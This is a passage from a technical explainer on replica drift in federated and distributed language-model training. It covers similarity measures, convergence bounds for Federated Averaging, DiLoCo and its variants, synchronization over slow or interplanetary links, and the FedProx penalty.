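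The last row of the table instead measures how much the clients lose by sharing a model at all, which is the best joint loss minus the average of the clients' own best losses. With equal curvatures, $\rho$ is zero, but each client has a loss of 12.5 at the shared optimum and could reach zero with its own model. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) uses this measure. Its test problem has 40 clients, each with a loss that is bowl-shaped near its own minimum and a straight slope farther out. Spreading the minima over a range of 200 instead of 20 raises the measure substantially, but the gradients barely change because no slope exceeds 1. Gradient dissimilarity can therefore understate a conflict between clients as well as overstate its effect on averaging.

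### Where in the network the replicas differ

A network's layers can drift by different amounts, and layers with different weights can compute the same thing. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) therefore compares replicas one layer at a time, using the layer's activations (its units' outputs) instead of its weights. One feeds the same inputs to both replicas and, for each replica, builds a table of how similar each input's activations are to every other input's. CKA is the similarity between the two tables, scaled so that 1 means a perfect match. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change its CKA.

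*No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) applied CKA to a seven-layer network that ten clients trained on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$. Every layer was less similar across clients than with IID data, and the least similar was the classifier, the final layer that turns features into answers. In a larger image network, Li and colleagues found that early layers agreed about as well at $\alpha=0.1$ as with near-IID data, and that drift diversity was also highest in the classifier. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) studied both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that clients with higher CKA also had higher accuracy.

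All of these are image classifiers. *PLayer-FL* (Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsov, 2025) extended the test to hospital records, clinical notes and tweets, with transformers among the models. The clients started from identical parameters and trained separately. After one pass over the data, the early layers were still very similar by CKA, while the later ones had diverged, and the gap widened with further training. The variance of the gradients and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of curvature, also rose sharply in the final layers.

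Zhao and colleagues' distances don't quite match this pattern. In their networks, skew raised weight divergence most in the last and first layers. Both results can hold if the first layer's weights can change a lot without changing which inputs produce similar activations there.

If drift is concentrated in the classifier, an averaged model may lose accuracy while keeping most of what the clients learned. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) tested this with ten clients and small image networks. On CIFAR-10, the averaged model scored 68.3% with IID data and 43.1% at $\alpha=0.05$. Training a new final layer on the full training set, with all other layers frozen, raised the accuracy of the model trained at $\alpha=0.05$ to 64.7%. Retraining its existing final layer on only 200 balanced images raised it to 53.3%. The useful features were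 therefore partly intact, but the model was no longer using them properly.

They also looked for circuits, the smallest sets of channels that are enough to recognize one class. The overlap between two clients' circuits for the same class fell from about 0.80 with IID data to 0.45 at $\alpha=0.05$. The averaged model never labeled a cat correctly, yet the researchers extracted a "cat" circuit from it that got every cat right. This perfect score is weaker evidence than the retrained final layers, which had to tell all ten classes apart, because it counts only pictures of cats, and a circuit that answered "cat" to everything would also get 100%. The researchers say it is still an open question whether language models behave this way.

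### Disagreement between outputs

The measures so far can all miss a change in behavior. A more direct check is to run two replicas on the same test inputs and count how often their predictions differ. Comparing their accuracy is not enough, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may make the same mistakes or may disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs.

Counting answers leaves out changes in confidence. Kim and Shin (2023), in *Learning From Drift*, therefore compare the probabilities that the local and global models give to each answer $y$ for the same input $x$:

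$$d(x,y)=\log p_{\text{local}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{global}}(y\mid x)$$

Averaging $d$ over the possible answers, weighted by the local model's probabilities, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the global model assigns a picture probabilities of 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", and after local training the local model assigns 90% and 10%. Both models answer "dog", so the count shows no disagreement, but the KL divergence is 0.23.

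Kim and Shin tracked how predictions diverged during local training with ten clients on CIFAR-10. Penalizing clients for moving their parameters or internal features away from the global model did not stop their predictions from diverging further with each step. A penalty on the classifier's parameters also made little difference, but a penalty on its outputs worked better. At least in this small image network, limiting parameter drift was not enough to keep predictions from diverging.

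Output measures depend on the choice of test inputs. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving every client the same probe set and comparing how the replicas arrange those inputs internally. On a dataset of clothing images at $\alpha=0.1$, some clients stood out round after round. But a replica that has changed only in how it handles one rare kind of request will match the others on almost every input of a general test set, so the change can be detected only if the test set contains that kind of request.

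## Choosing how often to synchronize

Raising the number of local steps $K$ saves communication but lets the replicas drift further apart. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) estimated the saving by simulating the training of a 10-billion-parameter language model across sites, with 0.8 seconds of computation per step. To keep the chips computing half the time, synchronizing every step required a link of about 105 gigabits per second. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced this to 1.4, and every 300 steps to 0.5.

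To work out how much drift hurts training, theorists compare two algorithms that both use $R$ communication rounds and $K$ gradients per client per round. In Federated Averaging, a client takes a step with each gradient, so its replica moves $K$ times before the server averages the replicas. In mini-batch SGD, every client computes all $K$ gradients at the server's current model, and the server averages them and takes one step. This is data-parallel training with a very large batch. It has no drift because the replicas never leave the shared model, but it takes only $R$ steps in total, while each client in Federated Averaging takes $KR$.

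### How many rounds Federated Averaging needs

Karimireddy and colleagues calculated how many rounds Federated Averaging needs to bring the joint loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. They describe the clients' gradient dissimilarity with two constants, $G$ and $B$. If $g$ is the length of the joint gradient at some point, the clients' squared gradient lengths there average at most $G^2+B^2g^2$. $G$ covers disagreement that remains even where the joint gradient is zero, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the joint gradient. Identical clients have $G=0$ and $B=1$. If the curvature of the losses lies between $\mu$ and $H$ in every direction, the number of rounds is, up to constants and logarithms,

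$$R \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu K S\,\epsilon} + \Bigl(1-\frac SN\Bigr)\frac{G^2}{\mu S\,\epsilon} + \frac{\sqrt{H}\,G}{\mu\sqrt{\epsilon}} + \frac{B^2H}{\mu}$$

Here $S$ of the $N$ clients take part in each round, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. Each term has its own cause:

- Gradient noise, $\sigma^2/(\mu KS\epsilon)$. Only this term shrinks as $K$ grows, because more gradients per round average out more noise.
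- Absent clients, $(1-S/N)\,G^2/(\mu S\epsilon)$. It vanishes when everyone takes part. Extra local steps don't help, since they add nothing about the data of the clients that are missing.
- Drift, $\sqrt{H}\,G/(\mu\sqrt\epsilon)$. It doesn't depend on $K$, because the guarantee requires a local learning rate that shrinks as $K$ grows. A round of many small steps then moves a replica about as far as a round of a few larger ones.
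- Uneven curvature, $B^2H/\mu$. Federated Averaging needs this many rounds even with exact gradients, full participation and $G=0$.

Making the target error 100 times smaller increases the noise and absence terms 100-fold and the drift term tenfold, while the last term hardly changes. With exact gradients and every client present, mini-batch SGD needs only about $H/\mu$ rounds, so by this guarantee local steps make training slower in that case.

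The drift term is not an artifact of a loose proof. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that for any $G$ and $\mu$ there are losses on which Federated Averaging, with two or more local steps per round, still has an error of at least order

$$\frac{G^2}{\mu R^2}$$

after $R$ rounds, even with exact gradients and full participation. Cutting the error 100-fold therefore takes ten times as many rounds. Mini-batch SGD removes a constant fraction of the error in every round on such losses. Federated Averaging can't match this because, as in the two-client example, a fixed learning rate takes it to the wrong point, and lowering the learning rate slows every round.

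### When local steps win

In practice, local steps usually work better than one large averaged step, and for years theory could not explain why. Woodworth (2020), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, noted that none of the many published analyses of Local SGD had matched the guarantee of mini-batch SGD, let alone improved on it. Woodworth (2021), in *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization*, gave the first guarantees under which Local SGD beats simple baselines, but showed that it is not optimal in general. For convex losses, simple variants of SGD attain the best possible guarantee, whether or not the clients' data differs.

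*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* settled what follows from limiting only how much the clients' gradients disagree at the joint optimum. Let $r$ be the distance from the starting point to that optimum. The best worst-case error that any method of this kind can guarantee is, up to constants,

$$\frac{Hr^2}{R^2}+\frac{\sigma r}{\sqrt{NKR}}$$

and mini-batch SGD with acceleration, a form of momentum, achieves it. Local SGD can't improve on $Hr^2/R$, even if the clients share an optimum exactly, their gradients are free of noise and $K$ is unlimited. With 100 rounds, this is 100 times the accelerated method's error.

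The server's step size matters too. In the earlier example, where two clients each correct one parameter and leave the other unchanged, plain averaging halves the error in each round. If the server moves twice as far as the average update and the clients train for long enough, the model reaches the optimum in one round. However, the lower bound covers problems where no server step size helps.

Local steps need a different kind of similarity between clients. For someone running a federation, the usual assumptions mean the following.

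- Gradients that differ by a limited amount everywhere, which for quadratic losses means equal curvature. If gradients are exact, one round at the start can then remove the difference: each client reports its gradient at the starting point and adds the gap between the average and its own to every later gradient. Few real federations are this simple.
- Gradients that nearly agree at the joint optimum. One model then suits almost every client. But this doesn't tell an engineer how many local steps are safe on the way there.
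- Similar curvature, meaning a small second-order heterogeneity $\tau$. In a linear model with squared error, clients then see similar inputs, though their answers may differ.

Patel's thesis concludes that local steps beat mini-batch and centralized methods if and only if $\tau$ is small. It also finds that a small $\tau$ is essential for a modified local algorithm on non-convex losses.

Patel and colleagues made the condition precise for Federated Averaging on convex losses. If the clients share an optimum and gradients are exact, their bounds on the error are, up to constants,

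$$\text{local steps: }\ \frac{Hr^2}{KR}+\frac{\tau r^2}{\sqrt R}\qquad\qquad \text{mini-batch: }\ \frac{Hr^2}{R}$$

When $K$ is large, the first part of the local bound is negligible, so local steps do better than mini-batch SGD if $\tau$ is below about $H/\sqrt R$. Above that threshold, they give no improvement on some problems. The clients' curvatures must differ by less than about a tenth of the largest curvature with 100 rounds, and by less than about a hundredth with 10,000, because the advantage over mini-batch SGD shrinks as rounds accumulate. If the clients' gradients also differ at the joint optimum, a further term proportional to that difference makes local steps less attractive.

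An engineer can't compute $\tau$ for a neural network, since it is a maximum over all parameter settings and pairs of clients. The theory gives a reason to expect long intervals to work when clients have similar data. Engineers usually choose $K$ by trying several values.

### DiLoCo

Language-model training is a favorable case. The replicas usually have a single objective, predicting the next token, and often train on random portions of one dataset. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, used this setting to push $K$ into the hundreds. Their algorithm has an inner loop and an outer one:

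1. Each replica copies the shared parameters $\theta$ and takes $K$ steps on its own data with AdamW. This optimizer keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and uses them to scale the step for that parameter.
2. Each replica $i$ computes its pseudo-gradient $\Delta_i$.
3. The system averages the pseudo-gradients into $\bar\Delta$ and passes the result to an outer optimizer with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running sum $v$ of past updates:

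$$v\leftarrow m v+\bar\Delta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_{\text{out}}(\bar\Delta+m v)$$

4. All replicas restart from the new $\theta$. Each keeps its own AdamW averages, because sharing them tripled the communication without much benefit.

The team chose $m=0.9$ and $\eta_{\text{out}}=0.7$. If the average pseudo-gradient stayed the same from round to round, the outer step would grow to $0.7/(1-0.9)=7$ times the pseudo-gradient's length. Momentum therefore amplifies movement that the replicas share round after round, while movement that changes sign between rounds mostly cancels in $v$. Plain averaging as the outer step performed poorly in these tests.

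The main experiment trained a 150-million-parameter transformer on C4, a dataset of web text. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, eight replicas trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The resulting model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same compute and data. A single model given eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long to train. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9% and cut communication by a factor of 20.

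Douillard and colleagues also tested replicas with different data. They clustered the text by its internal representation in a pretrained model and gave each replica one cluster. Random shards led to faster progress at first, but the final results were close, at 15.02 for clustered shards and 15.08 for random shards with eight replicas, and 14.96 and 14.95 with 64. Pseudo-gradients from clustered shards were less similar in direction, and the similarity fell further when the number of clusters rose from four to eight. More local steps, however, made the pseudo-gradients more similar. The team guesses that longer training averages out the noise and leaves a common direction.

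The experiment showed this robustness only under mild heterogeneity. The clusters contain different text, but every replica learns to continue the text it reads, and one large model can learn all the clusters. No replica was rewarded for giving the opposite answer to another replica's on the same prompt. Adding replicas also added data and compute, so the results don't show how much dividing a fixed amount of training among more replicas hurts performance.

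### More replicas and longer rounds

Charles and colleagues measured how much higher the final loss was than with data-parallel training when replicas synchronized every 30 steps. They trained each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter and divided each batch among the replicas. The table lists the increases in loss.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
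| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Adding replicas hurt performance less as models grew. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas did slightly better than data-parallel training, with less than a hundredth of the communication. The 10-billion-parameter run used settings extrapolated from the smaller models.

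Comparison with data-parallel training understates how much drift raises the loss, because outer momentum improves training by itself. A single replica trained with the outer optimizer cannot drift, and it beat data-parallel training at every model size. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas with the same outer optimizer had a loss 1.5% higher than the single replica.

Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their results, in which the loss is proportional to $P^{-0.0985}M^{0.0116}$ for $P$ parameters and $M$ replicas. Under this formula, doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 6.6%, and doubling the replicas raises it by about 0.8% at every model size. The formula therefore doesn't capture the pattern in the table, where the penalty for adding replicas shrinks as models grow.

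Across values of $K$ from 1 to 300, $K=1$ gave the highest loss. Among the larger values, the loss rose slowly with $K$, and more slowly for larger models. The best outer learning rate rose with both $K$ and the number of replicas, although one might expect a smaller rate to work better when replicas are further apart.

DiLoCo's loss rises quickly relative to data-parallel training beyond eight replicas. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, a model of 178 million parameters reached a loss of 2.881 with data-parallel training. DiLoCo with $K=30$ local steps per round reached 2.950 with 8 replicas, 3.077 with 32 and 3.355 with 128, the last being 16.5% worse than data-parallel. IsoLoCo, a different way of merging the updates, reduced that gap to 9.7%. Lengthening rounds from $K=30$ to $K=240$ with 8 replicas increased DiLoCo's loss by 2%, whereas going from 8 replicas to 64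 at $K=30$ increased it by 8%.

One reason is that, under a fixed budget, adding replicas leaves each one with less data per step. With 128 replicas, each computes its gradient on about 4,000 tokens, or two passages of text, so its updates are very noisy. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, identify a second reason, which applies even with $K=1$ and identically distributed data. Averaging the replicas after one plain gradient step is exactly equivalent to data-parallel training, but this doesn't hold for AdamW because it rescales each replica's gradient before the averaging.

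On its first step, for example, AdamW moves each parameter by about the same amount, in the direction set by the sign of its gradient. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for one parameter. Data-parallel training averages these to 1 and lowers the parameter. If each replica instead takes its own AdamW step, the two move the parameter by about the same amount in opposite directions, so its average barely changes. Belilovsky and colleagues therefore looked for inner optimizers that spread the noise in each replica's update evenly over all directions, so that no direction carries a large error into the average. With 96 replicas, the best of these optimizers lost up to 6% less performance relative to data-parallel training than existing methods did.

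A small rise in loss could still affect how the model performs later. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight replicas and 100 local steps. The loss fell smoothly but stayed 0.15 to 0.20 above that of the data-parallel run. After further training on dialogue and instructions, the DiLoCo model answered 24.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. The data-parallel model got 33.0%. A DiLoCo model that switched to data-parallel training after the first stage scored 24.5%.

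The team attributes this to lasting damage to the model's internal representations, but poor tuning could also explain it. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of this size with eight replicas, though they used different text and 30 local steps. The nanochat experiment is good evidence that later training doesn't always repair a bad start, but weaker evidence that DiLoCo necessarily causes one.

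### Changing the interval during training

A fixed synchronization interval $K$ is unlikely to suit a whole training run. The learning rate $\eta$ usually falls toward the end, so each local step moves a replica less and the replicas can go longer without synchronizing. The earlier Quadratic Synchronization Rule makes $K$ proportional to $1/\eta^2$. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts $K$ based on how the replicas behave.

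At each synchronization, AutoLoCo computes two numbers from the $N$ pseudo-gradients:

$$D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\Delta_i\|^2,\qquad C=\frac{N\|\bar\Delta\|^2}{D}$$

$D$ measures how far the replicas moved, and $C$ measures how much of that movement remained after averaging. $C$ is the reciprocal of drift diversity, so it is highest when all replicas make the same change and 0 when their changes cancel. The system corrects $D$ for the learning rate, then compares both numbers with their recent values. It tries a longer interval if they look normal and a shorter one if a moderate deviation persists or a severe one occurs even once. It also adjusts the outer momentum and learning rate, because a pseudo-gradient from a longer round represents more training.

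He and colleagues tested this on a model of 215 million parameters with eight replicas and 50,000 steps. AutoLoCo synchronized 73 times and reached a validation loss of 2.784, slightly lower than the 2.802 of DiLoCo, which synchronized 100 times at a fixed interval of 500 steps. Data-parallel training, which synchronized 50,000 times, reached 2.723. The Quadratic Synchronization Rule synchronized only 41 times but ended with a higher loss of 2.879.

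In a test with four replicas, adapting the interval alone saved the same 27% of synchronizations but gave a slightly higher training loss than DiLoCo (2.831 against 2.825). Adjusting the outer optimizer as well lowered the loss to 2.812, below DiLoCo's.

The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on a set of conversations. AutoLoCo cut the synchronizations from 65 to 49 and nearly matched the test loss of data-parallel training, reaching 0.877 against 0.875, while DiLoCo reached 0.911. On a programming test it scored 22.6%, closer to data-parallel's 25.6% than to DiLoCo's 15.2%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 32.9%, hardly better than DiLoCo's 32.7% and well below data-parallel's 37.2%. The AutoLoCo model therefore followed instructions less reliably than the data-parallel model despite having nearly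 the same loss, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

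## Synchronizing over slow, delayed or failing links

Between distant sites, the link sets a minimum for $K$. A pseudo-gradient takes time to send, because a link carries only so many bits per second, and time to travel, because no signal moves faster than light. Suppose a model takes up $s$ bits, the link carries $b$ bits per second, a signal needs $d$ seconds to cross it and a training step takes $t$ seconds. Two replicas that swap pseudo-gradients directly then need

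$$K \ge \frac{d + s/b}{t}$$

local steps for each exchange to finish before the next one starts. This assumes that they go on training while the data is in transit. If they stop and wait instead, they spend half their time computing at this minimum, and they need nine times as many steps per round to compute 90% of the time.

### A trillion parameters

A model of $10^{12}$ parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 16 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds to carry them, so with one-second steps $K$ has to be at least 160. Distance on Earth adds little delay, since a signal in optical fiber reaches the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second.

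| Second replica | One-way delay | Minimum $K$ from delay alone | Minimum $K$ with a 100 Gbps link | Link speed above which delay dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of Earth | 0.1 s | 1 | about 160 | 160,000 Gbps |
| Moon | 1.3 s | 2 | about 161 | 12,000 Gbps |
| Mars, nearest | 3 min | 180 | 340 | 89 Gbps |
| Mars, farthest | 22 min | 1,320 | 1,480 | 12 Gbps |

More sites or a different layout raise these figures. Eight data centers that pass the data around a ring need 1.75 times the bandwidth of two. If a server on Earth does the averaging, a replica on Mars also has to wait for the averaged result to come back. Compression shortens the transfer time but not the signal delay. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would cut the 160 seconds to 40.

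Delay also limits $K$, but only if one exchange must end before the next begins. Otherwise, the Earth replica could send a new pseudo-gradient every 160 seconds at any distance, with several on their way to Mars at once. Bandwidth therefore limits how often replicas can exchange updates, and each update is at least as old as the delay when it arrives.

Most published synchronization intervals are in the range that the Earth case requires. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) synchronized every 128 to 512 steps. The DiLoCo experiments described above went up to 1,000 steps, which is enough for Mars at its nearest but not at its farthest. Those models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so they are weak evidence about models with a trillion. The largest run over a slow link of these examples is DiLoCoX, which pre-trained a 107-billion-parameter model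 over 1-gigabit-per-second links, according to Import AI (2025). Sending that many parameters uncompressed at 2 bytes each would take almost half an hour, and the system used compression and kept training during the transfer.

### Stale updates

When replicas keep training during a transfer, the average they receive is stale because it was calculated from their earlier parameters.

One defense against stale updates is to take smaller steps. For example, if a parameter's best value is 0 and each update is meant to cover 90% of the remaining distance, fresh updates take it from 10 to 1 and then to 0.1. If every update arrives one round late, the first still takes the parameter from 10 to 1. But the replicas computed the second while the parameter was still at 10, so it subtracts another 9 and takes the parameter to −8. The parameter keeps swinging past 0, and the swings shrink by only about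 5% per round. If each update covered 10% of the distance instead, the delay would slow progress very little.

*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of continuing to train during the transfer. The experiments used a 134-million-parameter model, $K=30$ and the same total amount of data in every run.

| Method | What a replica applies | Loss, 4 replicas | Loss, 16 replicas |
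|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | This round's average, after waiting for it | 2.961 | 3.143 |
| Delayed DiLoCo | The previous round's average | 3.117 | 3.353 |
| Eager DiLoCo | The previous average, with the replica's own part replaced by its newest | 3.020 | 3.445 |
| LACCO | A shared update built from two versions of the model | 2.988 | 3.154 |

Eager DiLoCo helps with few replicas, but each replica applies a slightly different update, so replicas no longer start a round from the same point. With 16 replicas, it did worse than using old averages. LACCO keeps two versions of the shared model and trains them in turn for $K$ steps each. While replicas train one version, the pseudo-gradients from the other are in transit. Every replica applies the same updates, so the replicas stay consistent.

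The two versions can still drift apart, and Kopyshevskiy and colleagues suspect that this is why LACCO falls behind at long intervals. It matched DiLoCo at $K=15$, but at $K=75$ its loss was 3.103, compared with 3.016 for DiLoCo. The time LACCO saves depends on the link speed. For a 500-million-parameter model with 30 steps per round, each round took 52 seconds of training plus 49 seconds of transfer at half a gigabit per second. LACCO cut the round from 101 seconds to 54, but at 5 gigabits per second it saved only 7%.

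Staleness also arises when replicas work at different speeds. In a fully asynchronous system, a server applies each pseudo-gradient as soon as it arrives and sends back the latest parameters. Replicas don't wait for the slowest one, but its update may be based on a model that the server has already changed many times. The server can give old updates less weight, or use the outer momentum to estimate where the model has moved since.

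Stale updates are harder to use when workers hold different data. *HeLoCo* (2026) found that when workers have uneven speeds and non-IID data, parts of a stale pseudo-gradient can point against the direction in which the shared model is moving. HeLoCo therefore corrects updates according to their direction as well as their age.

Another approach is to train synchronously at first and allow delays later. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) tested this in a related setting, where different machines hold different layers of one model. The results were mixed, and the switch made training highly unstable with some adaptive optimizers.

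The timing of merges also matters when the link or the chips serve users. Twelftree and colleagues ran training beside a language-model service, where each merge took about eight seconds and could slow users' requests. Their scheduler, which weighed training progress against load, did no better than merging equally often at random times. A scheduler that forecast bursts of requests did better, reducing the share of late answers from 6.5% to 5.1%.

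### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Google DeepMind presented Decoupled DiLoCo, which was designed for failing machines as much as for slow links. It divides the chips into $M$ groups called learners. Each learner trains its own replica in lockstep internally and never waits for the other learners. A program called the synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors, holds the official parameters and outer momentum. Learners and synchronizer work as follows:

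1. The system splits the parameters into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. At each step, one fragment is due for synchronization, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps and the link carries a steady load.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Most of the experiments set this to one.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others to report. This grace window lasts at most about one training step.
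4. It merges the fragment from the learners that reported, weighting each one, and applies the outer optimizer.
5. Learners receive the new fragment about two steps after sending theirs and overwrite their own copy with it.

A learner that has processed $c$ tokens in $n$ steps since the fragment was last updated gets the weight $c \times c/n$. Suppose one learner has done 24 steps on a million tokens each, a slower one has done 12 such steps, and a third has lost half its chips and done 24 steps on half a million tokens each. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. The third learner gets less weight than the second, although both have processed 12 million tokens, because its smaller batches give noisier steps. This rule favors fast sites. If they held different data from slow ones, the merged model would be biased toward the fast sites' data, but in the experiments all learners trained on shards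 of the same mixture of text and images.

The merge also has to allow for replicas that move in different directions. The team found that the learners' pseudo-gradients were almost at right angles to one another, so the average of 16 was only about a quarter as long as each one. The team therefore averaged lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2% to 33.6%.

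The grace window proved essential in a test on two generations of chips. The slowest learners were already 18% behind the fastest before the team added further variation. Waiting for all eight learners left the chips idle part of the time. A quorum of one with no grace window eliminated the idle time, but the synchronizer usually merged one learner at a time, and the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the window brought the score back to 37.0% with no idle time.

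### Giving up consistency

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains its design through the CAP theorem, which concerns consistency, availability and partition tolerance in databases spread over several machines. If the network splits such a database in two, it must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. For training, the paper defines consistency as every chip having the same, globally synchronized weights. Availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when links are slow or unstable. Decoupled DiLoCo prioritizes availability and partition tolerance, whereas lockstep training prioritizes consistency.

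The team offers this as an analogy and doesn't prove such a theorem for training. A bank with two out-of-date copies of an account might pay out the same money twice, while a learner with slightly old weights still computes a mostly useful gradient. But because fragments arrive in turn, a learner's model at any moment combines parts last synchronized at different times, and the learners never all return to one shared state at once. A learner that has been away too long copies the parameters and optimizer state of a healthy one, then catches up on the updates it missed.

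To estimate the benefit, the team simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails every 13 seconds. Their real experiments used thousands of chips. Goodput is the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. With one learner, which is ordinary data-parallel training, goodput was 40%, even though the system could drop failed chips and continue with the rest. With eight learners, it was 80%. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. For 1.2 million chips, Douillard (2026) reports 88% against 27% in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, but the 27% is for a system that cannot drop failed chips. Goodput is 58% for a system that can.

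Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners produced models about as good as those from data-parallel training, though they scored slightly but consistently lower on image tasks. The table gives average benchmark scores, in percent, for runs without hardware failures.

| Parameters | Text, data-parallel | Text, decoupled | Images, data-parallel | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
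| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Failures did little additional harm. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, scored 69.8% on text and 58.6% on images, against 70.1% and 58.7% for data-parallel training without failures. After further training on instructions, the same model did worse than its data-parallel counterpart on a knowledge test (18.3% against 21.4%) and better on school mathematics (28.7% against 23.8%). These differences may well be noise, but they show that models with similar average scores can have different abilities. None of these tests measured whether the learners would refuse the same requests.

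The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronized training would have been, though the team calls the comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved bandwidth for the conventional run.

For the trillion-parameter model, a 24-step cycle would need at least 167 gigabits per second, even at 4 bits per parameter. On Mars, the obstacle would be how old the updates are when they arrive. Decoupled DiLoCo overlaps each transfer with two steps of training, and Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested delays of up to 75 steps. The delay would be 180 steps even when Mars is closest to Earth.

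### Delay and the speed of thought

The minimum $K$ depends on delay divided by step time, so faster computation has the same effect as greater distance. If a step took a microsecond instead of a second, 100,000 steps would pass before a signal reached the far side of the Earth.

Around 2011, futurists debated an argument that this ratio decides whether minds converge or diverge. In prehistory, a messenger needed months to cross a continent, more than a billion times as long as the millisecond in which a neuron can fire. People came up with new ideas and words much faster than they could spread them, so languages and cultures split. Today a message crosses the world in a few hundred milliseconds, and cultures have begun to converge.

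A mind running a million times faster than a human one would return the ratio to about 100 million, roughly its level before the telegraph. At a billion times human speed, the ratio would return to its prehistoric level. Light would travel only 30 centimeters in each second the mind experienced, so the core of any mind that made unified decisions would have to fit inside a desktop computer. On this view, a single mind or government spanning the planet would be unlikely at such speeds.

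Critics replied that the argument treats machines too much like people. They said an AI whose goals require it to consult distant parts of itself can wait for the answer, and need not always think at top speed. Others said that latency and bandwidth are different problems, and that minds separated by long delays could write longer messages, as people did when letters took months. Defenders of the argument replied that both problems get worse as thought speeds up, since a faster mind also receives fewer bits in each second of its own time. One participant cited electronic trading as evidence for the argument, because trading machines decide so quickly that, beyond a few kilometers, prices change before news of them can arrive.

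Results on replicas support only part of this argument. The ratio determines how many steps replicas take without fresh updates from one another, but not how far apart they end up. Clients with equal curvature can train alone for any number of steps and still average to the right answer, while label-skewed clients lost accuracy after one pass over their data. Replicas can also overwrite their own state with a shared one, which villages could not do with their languages.

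The same formula gives the slowdown from waiting. Replicas on Earth and Mars could stay in lockstep, with $K=1$, by pausing after every step until each other's gradients arrived. With the trillion-parameter model and a 100-gigabit link, each step would take 6 to 25 minutes.

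## Correcting drift in local training and in the average

Synchronizing more often limits drift, but many federations can't communicate more often. With $K$ kept large, drift can instead be corrected by changing what clients do during their local steps or what the server does with the results. The two-client example introduced earlier shows the effect of each change. The clients have minima at 0 and 10 and curvatures 1 and 9, which put the joint minimum at 9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and five local steps, plain Federated Averaging settles at 7.09.

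### FedProx: a penalty for moving away

The simplest change to local training is a penalty on distance from the server's model. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, called this method FedProx. A round works as follows:

1. The server sends its model $w_t$ to the chosen clients.
2. Each client $i$ trains on its own loss plus the penalty, $F_i(w)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$, so that a local step is $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,[\nabla F_i(w)+\gamma(w-w_t)]$.
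3. The server averages the results.

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. FedProx papers use $\mu$ for this, but in the formulas above $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. The extra term is zero at the first local step and grows as the replica moves away from its starting point.

A client with curvature $a_i$ that trains to completion stops where the gradients of its own loss and the penalty cancel, after covering a fraction $c_i=a_i/(a_i+\gamma)$ of the distance to its own minimum. With $\gamma=1$, client 1 covers half the distance and client 2 covers 90%, so the settling-point formula gives 6.43.

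| Penalty $\gamma$ | Settling point | Share of the remaining distance covered per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 6.43 | 70% |
| 10 | 8.39 | 28% |
| 100 | 8.93 | 5% |

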